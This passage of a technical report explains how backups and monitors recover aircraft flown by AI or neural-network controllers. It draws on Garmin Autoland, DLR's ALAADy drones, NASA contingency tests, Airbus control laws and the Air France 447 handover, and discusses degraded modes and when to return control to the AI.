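A climb takes an aircraft away from the ground, but it can't continue indefinitely, because the engine loses power as the air thins and the fuel eventually runs out. If the decision component is still failing by then, the backup needs somewhere to take the aircraft. A complete recovery therefore ends in a state that the aircraft can hold indefinitely without the decision component. Strictly, only standing on the ground qualifies. Proofs about backup sets treat hovering and circling as permanent, but a battery-powered drone may be able to hover for only twenty minutes before it has to land.

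### Where a climb makes things worse

A climbing aircraft may enter airspace that other aircraft are using. Airliners often cruise only 300 metres (1,000 feet) apart vertically, and the jet in the earlier example gained 520 metres just by levelling off from a 20-degree climb. Low-flying drones also have to stay below other traffic. Germany's ALAADy cargo project, summarised in *Unmanned Cargo Transport According to SORA* (2025), keeps its aircraft below 500 feet (about 150 metres), so a backup that climbed 200 metres to clear a hill would take one into airspace used by light aircraft.

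An aircraft that is already slow has to lower its nose. To get back from 40 to 50 metres per second, the cargo drone has to give up the 46 metres of height it gained by slowing down. Ice makes this worse by adding drag and reducing the wings' maximum lift. If ice removes a fifth of that lift, the stalling speed rises by 12 per cent. A climb through cloud may also collect more ice.

After an engine failure, a single-engined aircraft can only glide. With a glide ratio of 12, the cargo drone can travel 1.8 kilometres from a height of 150 metres in 36 seconds. If it turns back and the glide ratio stays the same, it loses about 94 metres in a half-circle at 45 degrees of roll, which leaves 56 metres to reach a landing place. A backup therefore has to choose the landing place almost at once. Garmin, the avionics maker, sells a function called Smart Glide, which automates some of the pilot's tasks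 after a loss of engine power. A helicopter can descend with its rotor turning freely in the airflow. According to AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026), the company Skyryse demonstrated automated touchdowns of this kind with a Robinson R66 in 2025.

### Recoveries by phase of flight

| Phase | Trigger | Manoeuvre | End state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Aircraft about to leave the taxiway | Slow down, then brake | Stopped on the taxiway |
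| Take-off run | Failure while there is still room to stop | Close the throttle and brake | Stopped on the runway |
| Any flight phase | Too much roll or pitch | Level off | Level flight, for a short time |
| Any flight phase | Engine failure | Glide towards a landing place | Landed within gliding range |
| Cruise | Geofence or hill ahead | Turn back | Circling or hovering in a safe area |
| Cruise | Decision component still failing | Divert | On approach to another airport |
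| Approach and landing | Nobody able to land the aircraft | Automatic landing | Stopped on the runway |
| Any flight phase | No controlled recovery left, or permitted area left | Parachute or engine shutdown | On the ground, ideally away from people |

An aircraft may need several of these recoveries in turn. Levelling off is the simplest, and many light aircraft have a button that makes the autopilot do it. But an aircraft flying at 50 metres per second covers 3 kilometres every minute, so among hills the backup soon has to turn.

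Circling needs a lot of room. At 50 metres per second and 30 degrees of roll, a full circle is almost 900 metres wide and takes 55 seconds. If the backup holds that roll angle in a wind of 5 metres per second, the circle drifts about 280 metres with every lap. A backup that has to stay inside a geofence must therefore correct for wind, which requires a reliable position measurement.

### Stopping a taxiing aircraft

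On the ground, an aircraft can reach its end state within seconds. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration by Collins Aerospace, based on a problem set by Boeing. A neural network used camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline, and the steering followed that estimate. The backup had to keep the aircraft on the taxiway or runway without stopping it needlessly, because an aircraft standing on a runway is a hazard to others.

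Three conventional monitors estimated the same distance. The preferred one added up satellite-measured velocity over time. The second looked for the centreline in the image with ordinary edge and pattern detection, and its result could also correct the drift of the first. The third used inertial sensors and was used only when the other two were unavailable. Its error grows quickly because it adds up acceleration twice. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared becomes half a metre after 10 seconds and 18 metres after a minute. A selector continually chose the monitor with the highest confidence.

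The backup could command normal speed, slow speed or a halt, depending on the aircraft's position and on where it would stop if it braked. Slowing down is useful because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. An aircraft taxiing at 10 metres per second and braking at 2 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If it is pointing 5 degrees off the centreline, it drifts 2.2 metres sideways while braking. At half the speed, it stops in about 6 metres and drifts half a metre. Slowing also gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, and often makes a halt unnecessary.

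The team deliberately trained the network badly to make it fail. One version learned only from morning images and ran at four in the afternoon, while another learned only from afternoon images and ran at noon. In the runs that Cofer shows, the monitors intervened in time to keep the aircraft safe. These are single runs, so they give no failure rate, and the team knew beforehand that the time of day was wrong. The test is still more relevant than most because the monitors were guarding a neural network that actually failed.

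The monitors and the backup were also easier to verify than the network, because a painted line is easy to detect and the backup only has to brake. This backup would not work in flight, where an aircraft cannot brake to a stop.

### Landing automatically with Garmin Autoland

Garmin's Emergency Autoland is the closest thing in service to a backup that takes an aircraft all the way to a standstill. It answers pilot incapacitation, not the failure of an AI, and its software follows fixed rules instead of a learned model. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, a notice about the first three certified models, lists three ways of activating it:

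- Anyone on board presses a button.
- The system notices erratic flying, steadies the aircraft and gets no response from the pilot.
- The aircraft has made an automatic emergency descent, for example after losing cabin pressure, and the pilot does not respond.

The first manoeuvre again only gives the system time to plan. The Air Current reports that Autoland holds the wings level and the speed steady, or climbs if terrain is near, while it works out a destination and a route based on runway length, wind, precipitation and other factors. It also sends a distress call and waits 25 seconds so that controllers can move other aircraft out of the way. It then flies a satellite-guided approach, circling down near the airport if it arrives too high. After touchdown it brakes to a stop on the runway and shuts down the engine.

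The FAA lists many limits of Autoland. The system avoids known terrain and significant weather, but not other aircraft. It does not check for notices of closed runways, and it may land against the flow of traffic. If it loses the satellite signal, it flies straight on without attempting to land until the signal returns, which an aircraft among mountains cannot do for long.

The UK Civil Aviation Authority counted more than 800 new aircraft with Garmin Autoland in mid-2024. *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026) reports that by October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft of over 15 models had the system, nearly 250 of them as a retrofit. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded activation in a real emergency.

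That activation took place in Colorado on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers was climbing through 23,000 feet (about 7,000 metres) after leaving Aspen when it suddenly lost cabin pressure. According to the operator's statement in AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025), the pilots put on their oxygen masks at once, and the emergency descent mode and Autoland engaged automatically. The system chose an airport near Denver and landed the aircraft there. The pilots were conscious throughout but left the system in control because they were in cloud, among mountains and in icing conditions.

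Meanwhile, Autoland was announcing by radio that the pilot was incapacitated. Another pilot in the area recorded one of the crew saying that they could talk only on the emergency frequency, and somebody else replied that they would have to cancel Autoland to change it. In a comment below Ryan's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*, a reader raises a more serious objection, that the system held 18,000 feet for ten minutes while crossing the mountains with an unpressurised cabin, although lower ground to the west would have allowed an earlier descent. Nobody has confirmed this account, but it illustrates how a recovery designed for one failure may work poorly for another.

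One success shows that the whole sequence can work outside testing, but it provides almost no evidence about reliability. At the 95 per cent confidence level, it is consistent with a system that fails 19 times out of 20. Garmin's flight tests provide better evidence. They began in 2014 and produced the first fully automatic landing in early 2016.

Garmin did not have to show that its system was as reliable as an airliner's automatic landing system. Phil Straub, who heads its aviation division, told The Air Current that the chances of a good outcome are "really quite low" once the pilot is incapacitated, so a less reliable system still helps. The FAA and EASA largely accepted this argument, and the King Air's flight manual limits use of the system to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation.

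As with ground-collision avoidance, the argument does not apply to an AI pilot that fails more often than human pilots become incapacitated. Suppose a lone pilot becomes incapacitated once in a million flight hours and Autoland fails once in 100 uses. Together, they would cause one crash in 100 million hours. If Autoland instead backed up the earlier network, which makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 hours, there would be one crash in 100,000 hours. Reliable Robotics, which is developing an autopilot for every phase of normal flight, therefore designs it to meet or exceed the full requirements for small aircraft and automatic landing.

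### Ending the flight on purpose: ALAADy

*Geofencing requirements for onboard safe operation monitoring* (Torens, Nikodem and colleagues, 2020) describes flights by the German Aerospace Center's (DLR) ALAADy drones, carrying about a tonne of cargo around 600 kilometres over sparsely populated country. A monitor compares the drone's position with its permitted area, and the backup ends the flight if the drone leaves it.

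The design deliberately leaves out the redundancy that aircraft normally have. DLR's *Realisation of a prototype* explains that safety comes instead from restricting where and how the drone flies, so that a crash can become an economic risk. In the risk assessment that Torens and colleagues use, a drone flying near gatherings of people or busy airspace must stay within its permitted volume, leaving it less than once in 10,000 flight hours. That is 100,000 times less strict than the airliner limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The difference is defensible because a buffer of thinly populated land surrounds the permitted area, and no single failure may carry the drone beyond that buffer.

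The simplest rule makes the buffer as wide as the drone's height above the ground, so a drone at 150 metres needs a 150-metre buffer. But an object falling from that height with a horizontal speed of 50 metres per second takes 5.5 seconds to land and travels about 280 metres forward if air resistance is ignored. The assessment gives this rule only a low rating for robustness. For a higher rating, the designer has to consider the weather and the drone's behaviour in emergencies, and prove with population data that fewer people are at risk.

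DLR's demonstrator is a converted gyroplane with a rotor 8.4 metres across. Airflow turns the rotor, which can lower the aircraft softly, like a parachute, if the engine or control system fails. DLR says the aircraft weighs 450 kilograms and is meant to carry up to 200. A team steered it by radio in its first flight tests, Aerospace Testing International reports, so those flights tested the aircraft and its safety measures more than its autonomy.

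A second phase from 2022 to 2024 found that conventional parachutes are unsuitable at such low heights, which rules out the most obvious alternative to the rotor. The parachute of the hexarotor described earlier might have the same problem close to the ground. The project also found that officially recognised methods for proving that a safety measure works were incomplete or inadequate. The European standard described in iTeh Standards' *Aerospace series* may fill part of this gap, since it sets tests for the architecture of flight termination systems, the descent and measures that soften the impact.

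Termination is the only recovery that deliberately gives up the aircraft, so its safety depends on what is below. During a show over Sydney's Darling Harbour in May 2026, almost 90 of about a thousand drones fell into the water, apparently because of radio interference. Nobody was hurt, but the same fall over a crowded street could have killed people.

### NASA's automatic contingency tests

A drone flying over a city needs more than one recovery manoeuvre and a rule for choosing between them. Ancel, Moore and colleagues, in *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, tested such a rule on an eight-rotor drone at NASA's Langley Research Center. An independent computer monitored an ordinary commercial autopilot and could command it to hover, fly to an assigned landing point or land immediately. In 61 flights, the computer only recorded the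 commands it would have sent. In 54 more, flown between July 2022 and October 2023, the autopilot carried out the commands.

| Hazard | Trigger | Action | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor satellite navigation | Too few satellites or too much position uncertainty | Land immediately | 1 |
| Low battery | Less than 200 seconds of flight left | Land immediately | 1 |
| Lost radio link to the pilot | Control signal below its minimum | Fly to the assigned landing point | 2 |
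| Obstacle | Less than 15 metres away | Hover | 3 |
| Possible loss of control above people | Likelihood and expected harm both matter | Land immediately or at the assigned point | 1 or 2 |

For the last hazard, the computer calculated where the drone would fall if it lost control at that moment. It then calculated the probability of a casualty from the number of people there, the shelter that buildings gave them and the energy of the impact. The researchers raised the assumed likelihood of losing control by setting a constant wind of 8 metres per second in the software, without damaging any motors, so the recommended action changed as the drone flew over virtual crowds and buildings.

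A separate monitor checked whether the autopilot could carry out each order. A drone with bad position data cannot hover in one place or find its landing point, but it can still descend, so the monitor allowed an immediate landing from any state. The monitor never had to refuse an order in flight, so only laboratory tests exercised its refusal logic.

When two hazards coincided, the software took the action with the higher priority. On one flight the drone was in a narrow gap between two virtual buildings and close to a dense virtual crowd. The obstacle monitor recommended hovering, the crowd monitor recommended landing immediately, and the drone began to descend. The software followed its rule correctly, but the rule is open to question because a controlled descent, though gentler than a fall, could bring the drone down among the people on a real street.

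In another flight, the researchers expected the drone to hover near a building, but the autopilot first detected a weak signal to the ground station and headed for a landing place under its own built-in safety rule. NASA's software could not control this decision. A rule for choosing recoveries works only if it applies to every function that can order one.

The tests show that the software can detect hazards, rank them and change the autopilot's mode in time. A pilot usually took over within seconds and flew on to the next test point, so the tests do not show that the drone would have completed the recoveries. The commercial autopilot also flew every recovery. If it had failed, the drone would have had no verified controller to replace it, as Ancel and colleagues acknowledge.

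### When two monitors want different recoveries

Under the ASTM standard, backups follow a fixed order of priority. For a crewed aircraft, it is natural to put avoiding the ground before avoiding other aircraft, because the ground will certainly be there and the other aircraft may turn away. Nagarajan and colleagues trace an alternative back to work at NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center, where Hook and co-workers studied layered monitors for drones in 2018. In 2020, Skoog, Hook and Ryan proposed settling conflicts between monitors by comparing risks.

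The difference appears when the best way to avoid one threat makes another worse. Suppose a cargo drone is heading for a hill while a light aircraft crosses above it, and the backup can estimate the chance of each collision.

| Manoeuvre | Hits the hill | Hits the aircraft | Either collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight climb | 1% | 30% | 31% |
| Level flight | 90% | 1% | 91% |
| Climbing turn | 3% | 2% | 5% |

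A rule that always puts terrain first would choose the straight climb, because it is the best way to miss the hill. Comparing the total risk favours the climbing turn. If only harm to people counts, level flight is best, even though it almost certainly destroys the drone. The hillside is empty, but the light aircraft may have four people on board. In that case, the expected number of deaths is 1.2 for the climb, 0.08 for the climbing turn and 0.04 for level flight. An order of priority copied from a crewed fighter could therefore be wrong for a pilotless aircraft.

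The weakness of comparing risks is that somebody has to verify the software that estimates the percentages, and an error could lead to a worse choice than a fixed order would. Ancel and colleagues are investigating machine learning and coordination with traffic avoidance for this purpose. They note that simple rules may be easier to assure but can limit how flexibly and efficiently the aircraft operates.

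The backup must also avoid switching back and forth between manoeuvres. If the ground monitor triggers a climb, the traffic monitor cancels it two seconds later and the ground monitor triggers it again, the drone may complete neither manoeuvre. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes "latched" backups, which keep control until the aircraft meets a set condition. Latching prevents the switching, but the latched manoeuvre has to allow for later threats. A single monitor that simulates each manoeuvre against all limits at once, as in the backup set method, avoids some of these conflicts.

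### Letting an AI choose the fallback

A list of approved landing sites does not show whether a site is currently clear, for example if a market has opened there. In Aerospace Testing International, Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts of Queensland University of Technology argue that an autonomous aircraft in trouble has to assess its surroundings, choose the landing place with the least risk and then reach it. The nearest place may not be the safest. Several researchers want to use large language models for the first two tasks, or vision-language models, which also take images as input.

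The model's response time is an obstacle, because an aircraft flying at 50 metres per second travels 150 metres during a three-second wait. Sinha, Pavone and colleagues address this in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) with two stages. A fast classifier converts each observation into a list of numbers and compares it with those from normal operation. If the observation looks unusual, a slower language model determines whether to use a fallback and selects which one. Until it answers, the controller follows a path from which every fallback is still possible.

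In tests, the fast classifier detected anomalies better than GPT models that reasoned about the scene in words, even when the classifier used a fairly small language model. The researchers demonstrated the method on quadrotors and autonomous vehicles. The guarantee covers the slow model's delay but not the quality of its answer. If the classifier misses an anomaly, the slow model never evaluates it, and if the slow model selects a bad fallback, the controller will still carry it out.

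*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025), by Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, describes a method that does the slow reasoning before a failure occurs. During normal flight, a model identifies safe places to go and what might go wrong. When a monitor later triggers a fallback, a fast planner steers towards one of these places and around areas classified as dangerous. The method classified danger more accurately than querying a slow reasoning model at the last moment, and it improved safety in simulation and on a real quadrotor. It still depends on recognising changes in the scene, because a place chosen a minute earlier may no longer be clear.

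The main objection to such a backup is that nobody can verify a large vision-language model, so it would need a backup of its own. The model may also fail in the same unfamiliar conditions as the network it backs up. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues planned for this kind of problem in a proposed test of a neural network in formation flight. They added a safety filter, then limits that disconnect both the network and the filter, and finally a human pilot on board. A pilotless aircraft needs something else in place of the pilot.

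Designers can reduce the problem by letting the model recommend a landing place without flying the aircraft. Verified software would first remove unreachable places from the list of options, and would fly a default recovery if the model's recommendation came too late or was not on the list. The model could still choose a poor place from those that remain. The hardest judgement would also stay unverified, because the software can prove that a drone will reach a roof but cannot determine whether people are standing on it.

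## Flying on with reduced performance, and returning control

An aircraft often doesn't need to land at the nearest safe place after a failure. If the neural network that plans a cargo aircraft's route stops working, the engine and autopilot may still work, and the aircraft could follow a route that engineers checked before take-off. Designers who allow this have to decide beforehand what the aircraft may still do after each failure and when it may return to normal operation.

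### Measuring what is left after a failure

Nagarajan and colleagues note that designers can use the ASTM architecture for graceful degradation by stepping from one backup function to another, although that is not its main purpose. They cite *A Framework for Scalable Analysis and Design of System-Wide Graceful Degradation…* (Shelton, Koopman and Nace, 2003), which defines the term using utility, a measure of how useful the system is with a given set of working parts. A system degrades gracefully if its utility falls in proportion to what has failed.

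Suppose a cargo aircraft depends on a planner P, navigation N and basic flight control F. An on-time delivery counts as 1, a late one as 0.8, a safe landing somewhere else as 0.3 and the loss of the aircraft as 0. The utility U is then

- 1 if P, N and F all work,
- 0.8 if only P has failed,
- 0.3 if N has failed and F still works,
- 0 if F has failed.

If the backup could only end the flight safely, losing the planner (the second line) would reduce U from 1 to 0.3 instead of 0.8. Losing navigation causes the same drop, even though an aircraft that has lost only its planner can still determine its position. The difference of 0.5 is the value of having a degraded mode.

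If each of the three functions has five parts, there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, combinations of working and failed parts. Shelton, Koopman and Nace avoid assessing them all by dividing the system into subsystems and assessing each one separately. That leaves 32 combinations for each function and eight for the functions together, or 104 in all. A part that serves several functions, such as a battery, has to appear in each of them, or the analysis will miss the worst failures.

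Designers need to assess safety separately from utility when deciding whether a flight may continue, because a mode that delivers the cargo late may endanger more people than an early landing. Degraded modes are attractive partly for economic reasons. In an experiment with car computers, Weiss and Steinhorst fitted about twice as many critical applications on the same hardware with graceful degradation as with active redundancy, which keeps duplicates running.

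### Stepping down through control laws

For decades, airliners have been designed to lose capabilities in planned steps when systems fail. On an Airbus A330, computers convert the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces, using rules called control laws. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, describes these laws in its 2012 report on the loss of Air France flight 447.

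| Law | Stick forward or back commands | Stick left or right commands | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Load factor | Roll rate | Attitude, load factor, high speed and stall |
| Alternate 1 | Load factor | Roll rate | Reduced, with a stall warning only |
| Alternate 2 | Load factor | Ailerons and spoilers directly | Reduced, with a stall warning only |
| Direct | Elevators directly | Ailerons and spoilers directly | None, with a stall warning only |

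The computers decide on the step by comparing sensor readings. They normally use the middle one of three airspeed readings. If one differs too much from the other two, they reject it and average the remaining pair. If those two then disagree, the computers reject both and change to alternate 2. They also change if the airspeed they are using falls by more than 30 knots in one second, a drop that no airliner experiences in normal flight.

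According to Jackson and colleagues, the Boeing 777's simpler secondary controller keeps the aircraft within the older 747's range of speeds and manoeuvres, rather than removing protections one at a time. The aircraft loses some optimised behaviour, but the pilot gets a design with a long record.

The lowest step is also trusted because it is simple. *Evaluation of an Independent Flight Control Law Monitor* (Hübener, Luckner and Weber) describes a monitor for errors in the normal law, and suggests switching to a law so simple that engineers can prove it free of errors. *List of Potential Errors in Flight Control Laws* (Chernetsov and Laabs, 2023), from the same project, assumes that the direct law has no errors because it is simple, which is weaker than proving it. The drawback of a simple law is that the pilot has to do the work that the law no longer does. An aircraft with nobody on board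 cannot use a direct law, except perhaps through a fast radio link, so its lowest step still has to be an automatic controller.

### Flying without an airspeed reading

Two engineers at DLR designed such a controller for the loss of every airspeed sensor. The force from a control surface grows with the square of airspeed, so a given elevator movement has only about a third as much effect at 185 knots as at 330. A normal control law adjusts its corrections for airspeed. Without a speed reading, it could correct too weakly, or so strongly that the aircraft oscillates.

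Ossmann and Joos, in *Combining sensor monitoring and fault tolerant control to maintain flight control system*, use fixed corrections instead. With q for the pitch rate, n for the measured load factor and n_ref for the commanded one, the elevator command η is

dx/dt = θ₁q + θ₂n + θ₃n_ref

η = x + θ₄q + θ₅n + θ₆·dq/dt.

The first line accumulates past errors, so the load factor eventually settles at the commanded value. The second adds an immediate correction. An optimiser set the six constants θ₁ to θ₆ by minimising the worst result over many speeds, altitudes, weights and flap settings.

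At more than 220 points in the operating range, the aircraft responded to the stick about as well as with the normal control law. The engineers then checked stability in 214 flight conditions, and in all of them the strength of the corrections could have doubled before the aircraft became unstable. This is a fair check because stability margins were not among the optimiser's goals.

The backup law runs only when all three airspeed sensors have failed. Monitors check each of the six airspeed and angle-of-attack sensors without using the other five, so the normal law can continue with a single good sensor of each kind. If only the angle-of-attack sensors fail, the normal law continues without stall protection.

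In an industrial validation campaign, the monitors raised no false alarms in about 3,000 simulated flights without faults and missed no faults in another 3,000. They took 0.87 seconds on average to detect a fault and 11.04 seconds at worst. There is much less evidence for the backup law, because most of these flights tested stall and speed protection, which the law does not have. In ten flights with an autopilot, wind gusts and turbulence, the flight path strayed by less than 2 degrees, but only three of the ten used the backup law. In another flight, all six sensors suddenly gave false readings. The monitors reacted in only 0.08 seconds, but the aircraft's vertical speed was severely disturbed before the autopilot corrected it.

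Ossmann and Joos compare their law with the usual practice of dropping to direct law after a total loss of airspeed data. The A330 already improved on that practice with a variant the BEA calls alternate 2B, which keeps the load-factor law in pitch and fixes some of its settings at the values for 330 knots. The larger advance in their DLR design is that the autopilot can stay engaged.

### Four modes for a cargo aircraft

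An AI-flown aircraft can similarly reduce its functions in stages, stopping planning first while it continues to fly. In this example, the cargo drone from the earlier sections is flying at 50 metres per second with 120 kilometres to go. It has a learned planner, a conventional autopilot, two navigation units, a terrain monitor and an automatic landing function.

| Mode | What has failed | What still works | New limits | Exit condition |
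|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AI planning | Nothing | Everything | At least 150 m above ground; up to 45° of roll | Planner's output is invalid or late, or the backup has taken over twice: fixed route |
| Fixed route | Planner | Autopilot, both navigation units, terrain monitor, automatic landing | At least 300 m above ground; up to 30° of roll; no ice or storms on the route | Route blocked or one navigation unit lost: hold and divert. Planner passes its checks: full AI planning |
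| Hold and divert | Planner, and either the route or one navigation unit | Autopilot, one navigation unit, terrain monitor, automatic landing | Circle in a reserved area, then follow a stored route to the nearest approved airfield | Route clear and both units working within five minutes: fixed route. Final approach or another failure: land |
| Land | Planner and both navigation units, or another function needed to reach the airfield | Attitude control, inertial sensors, radar altimeter | Nearest suitable site within two minutes' flying | Stopped on the ground |

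Suppose the planner's output freezes while the aircraft is close to a hill. The backup first climbs away from the hill, then the autopilot continues the climb to 300 metres and joins the nearest stored route. Climbing there from 150 metres at an angle of 6 degrees takes about 30 seconds. The extra height makes up for having no planner to steer round unexpected obstacles. The operator has to reserve the airspace for the higher route beforehand or choose a lower route with wider side margins.

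This plan restricts the AI even while the AI is working. The autopilot can join a stored route only if the aircraft is close enough to one and can climb over any hill in between. The planner must therefore keep the aircraft where the fixed-route mode would work, just as it must keep the aircraft where the climb would work.

Fuel limits how long the aircraft can hold and still resume its delivery. If it has fuel for 60 minutes, needs 40 to reach its destination and must keep 15 in reserve, it can circle for five minutes and still complete the delivery. After that, it can only divert. If an approved airfield is 15 minutes away, the aircraft can circle for 30 minutes in total before it must leave.

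The two-minute limit in the last mode comes from the inertial sensors. With the constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared from the taxiing example, the estimated position would be 72 metres off after two minutes and 450 metres off after five. An error of 72 metres is tolerable for a wide, empty field but not for a narrow runway.

### When the mission may continue

The aircraft should fly on towards its destination only if the functions that still work cover every remaining phase of the flight, including the landing. A failed landing camera does not affect the cruise, but it may rule out a destination where the automatic landing depends on that camera. The aircraft must also still manoeuvre well enough. Hübener and colleagues require a degraded regional jet to be able to reach 1.3 g within two seconds of a pull-up command, drop to 0.8 g within two seconds of a push-over, and change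 its bank by 45 degrees within 3.8 seconds. A cargo drone that can roll at only 10 degrees per second would fail the bank requirement, because it needs at least 4.5 seconds.

Those figures come from a simplified simulation test. *Test Conditions for Evaluation of FCL-Monitor Effectiveness* (Chernetsov, 2023), a technical note from the same project, also lists flutter and excessive vibration among the conditions that prevent continued safe flight. The simulator could not reproduce either, so a real aircraft would need further checks.

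The aircraft must also be able to survive the next failure. Once the autopilot has replaced the planner, something else has to be ready to replace the autopilot. Nagarajan and colleagues write that the monitor should take into account whether each backup is still available and sound, but the standard's committee left this out of the requirements because it considered it too specific to individual designs. The designer is therefore responsible for ensuring that the monitor never relies on a backup that has already failed.

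A single-engined aircraft may lose its engine next. Ignoring turns, the drone can glide 3.6 kilometres from a height of 300 metres, twice as far as from 150. The higher fixed route therefore brings more landing places within reach as well as clearing more obstacles. The aircraft should not take that route if any part of it still has no landing place within gliding range.

The system needs enough information to judge whether a fault will spread, even when it can't identify the exact cause in flight. If the planner's software crashed, the autopilot is probably unaffected, but if the planner failed because its position data was wrong, the autopilot would follow the stored route in the wrong place. Comparing the radar altimeter with the terrain map could reveal the position error, since the measured height above the ground would not match the map. When the cause stays unclear, it is safer to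 treat everything that shares inputs with the failed component as suspect and divert.

The last condition is that people on the ground face no added risk. If losing the planner doubles the chance of a crash per minute, the rest of the flight must have at most half the exposure of the original plan, where exposure is the average number of people in the area where the aircraft might fall, multiplied by the flight time. Suppose the original route had an average of 0.1 people in that area over 40 minutes. Its exposure was 4 person-minutes, so the new limit is 2. A fixed 40-minute route over emptier country, with an average of 0.05 people, just meets the limit. A 15-minute diversion over a town, with an average of 0.4 people, has an exposure of 6 and exceeds it, so landing sooner is not always safer for people below.

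### Returning control to the AI

After a recovery, the monitor could return control as soon as the aircraft is back inside the trigger threshold, but Nagarajan and colleagues warn of "chattering", in which control switches rapidly between the decision component and the backup. If the network is still commanding a descent, the aircraft will immediately cross the threshold again and the backup will take over.

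The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means setting a stricter threshold for returning control than for taking it. In the earlier altitude-floor example, with every allowance included, the backup takes over at 36 metres above the floor when the aircraft is sinking at 10 metres per second. The monitor might return control only when the aircraft is at least 100 metres above the floor and no longer sinking. A brief gust or small sensor error then can't switch control back and forth.

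Rapid switching can be dangerous even if every takeover succeeds. Suppose the drone stalls at 35 metres per second in level flight and loses 1 metre per second in each pull-up. At 50 metres per second, its wings can produce 2 g. After eight takeovers without time to accelerate between them, it is flying at 42 metres per second and can produce only 1.44 g, less than the 1.5 g used to set the backup's trigger threshold. The ninth recovery would therefore need more height than the monitor has allowed.

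Two controllers that each steady the aircraft can also unsettle it by alternating. After a change of controller, a disturbance such as an unwanted pitching motion may first grow before it dies away. Suppose that after t seconds it is at most c·e^(−at) times its original size, where c is greater than 1. If each controller flies for at least T seconds, the disturbance shrinks from one change to the next provided that

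T > (ln c)/a.

With c at 3 and a at 0.5 per second, T must be more than 2.2 seconds. But the monitor must be able to take control from the AI at any moment, so the AI's turn may be very short. The backup's turn must then offset the growth after both changes of control, which takes 4.4 seconds. During this minimum dwell time, the backup keeps control whatever the AI commands. The calculation assumes that the AI also steadies the aircraft when flying it, so it does not justify returning control to a faulty AI.

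The planner needs a fresh check before it regains control. While the backup flies, the planner can run without controlling anything, and the monitor can test whether the planner's commands are valid, on time and within the aircraft's limits. The system can also test the planner on stored situations with known answers. These checks can confirm that a restarted computer is working again, but they are much weaker at detecting a flaw from training, because the planner may pass every stored test and still dive at the same kind of hill as before. The aircraft should therefore leave the situation that caused the failure before the monitor returns control. After a second takeover, it should stay in the fixed-route mode for the rest of the flight.

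The length of the check before control returns to the AI also matters, because missing a failure is usually worse than flying a fixed route for a few more minutes. The slowest detection in the DLR tests took 11 seconds, so a ten-second check could have missed that fault.

After a disagreement between speed readings on the A330, the autopilot stayed off until the crew pressed a button. But the flight director, which uses two bars on the display to show the pilot where to point the nose, came back by itself once enough sensors had agreed for about one second. That short confirmation time contributed to the confusion on Air France 447.

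### Handing over to a human: Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 with 228 people on board was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, cruising at 35,000 feet (about 10,700 metres) over the Atlantic. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, then the automatic thrust control, and the flight controls changed from normal to alternate law. The captain was resting, and the two co-pilots had to fly by hand.

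The aircraft was still flyable. The pitch law held it practically level without any input, so the pilots needed to make only small corrections, mainly in roll. Instead, the pilot flying moved the stick sideways almost from stop to stop and pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. Less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, it had left its normal flight range. It stalled and fell into the sea at 2:14:28, killing everyone on board.

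The crew received signals about the change. After 11 seconds, the other pilot announced that they had lost the speeds and then mentioned alternate law. The stall warning later sounded continuously for 54 seconds. But the BEA found that the crew got no clear message that the speed readings disagreed. The message about alternate law read "PROT LOST", although protection against excessive load factor remained, and it did not identify which alternate law was active. The pilot flying may still have believed that the aircraft could not stall.

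Other parts of the system gave misleading cues. The flight director bars disappeared and returned several times, and sometimes commanded a nose-up attitude. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid below that speed. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid and the warning started again. Alternate law had also removed stall protection but kept automatic trim, which moved the tailplane from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute and left it there.

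The BEA also criticised the safety case, which assumed that pilots would first steady the aircraft, then diagnose the fault and find the right procedure. A startled crew may fail to steady the aircraft, and then it cannot go on to diagnose the fault. Crews in earlier incidents had repeatedly failed to apply the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and neither co-pilot on flight 447 had trained for it at high altitude. Jackson and colleagues see a similar difficulty in cars, because people's attention fades while they supervise automation.

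Courts have disagreed about who was responsible for the crash. In 2023 a lower court acquitted Airbus and Air France. The court found errors of imprudence but no certain causal link to the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) reports that in May 2026 an appeals court found both companies guilty of manslaughter and solely responsible, and that both said they would appeal.

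The left display showed the wrong airspeed for 29 seconds, and the right display for at most 61. An automatic mode that held the aircraft level for just over a minute might therefore have made the handover unnecessary. The DLR law is a candidate, but the evidence for it comes from a handful of simulated flights, and it has no stall protection of its own.

The cargo drone can avoid a sudden handover by staying in its fixed-route or holding mode until a remote pilot accepts control. One circle at 30 degrees of roll takes 55 seconds, which gives the pilot time to read a message stating what has failed, what still works and which limits apply. If the pilot does not answer before the drone reaches its fuel limit for holding, the drone diverts.

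## When reduced performance is enough and when full redundancy is needed

A cargo drone that loses its planner in cruise can fly a stored route or circle until a remote pilot answers. If it loses its landing function three metres above the runway, it has no time to wait and may be too low to climb away. Whether a simple backup is enough depends on what the aircraft needs at the moment of failure.

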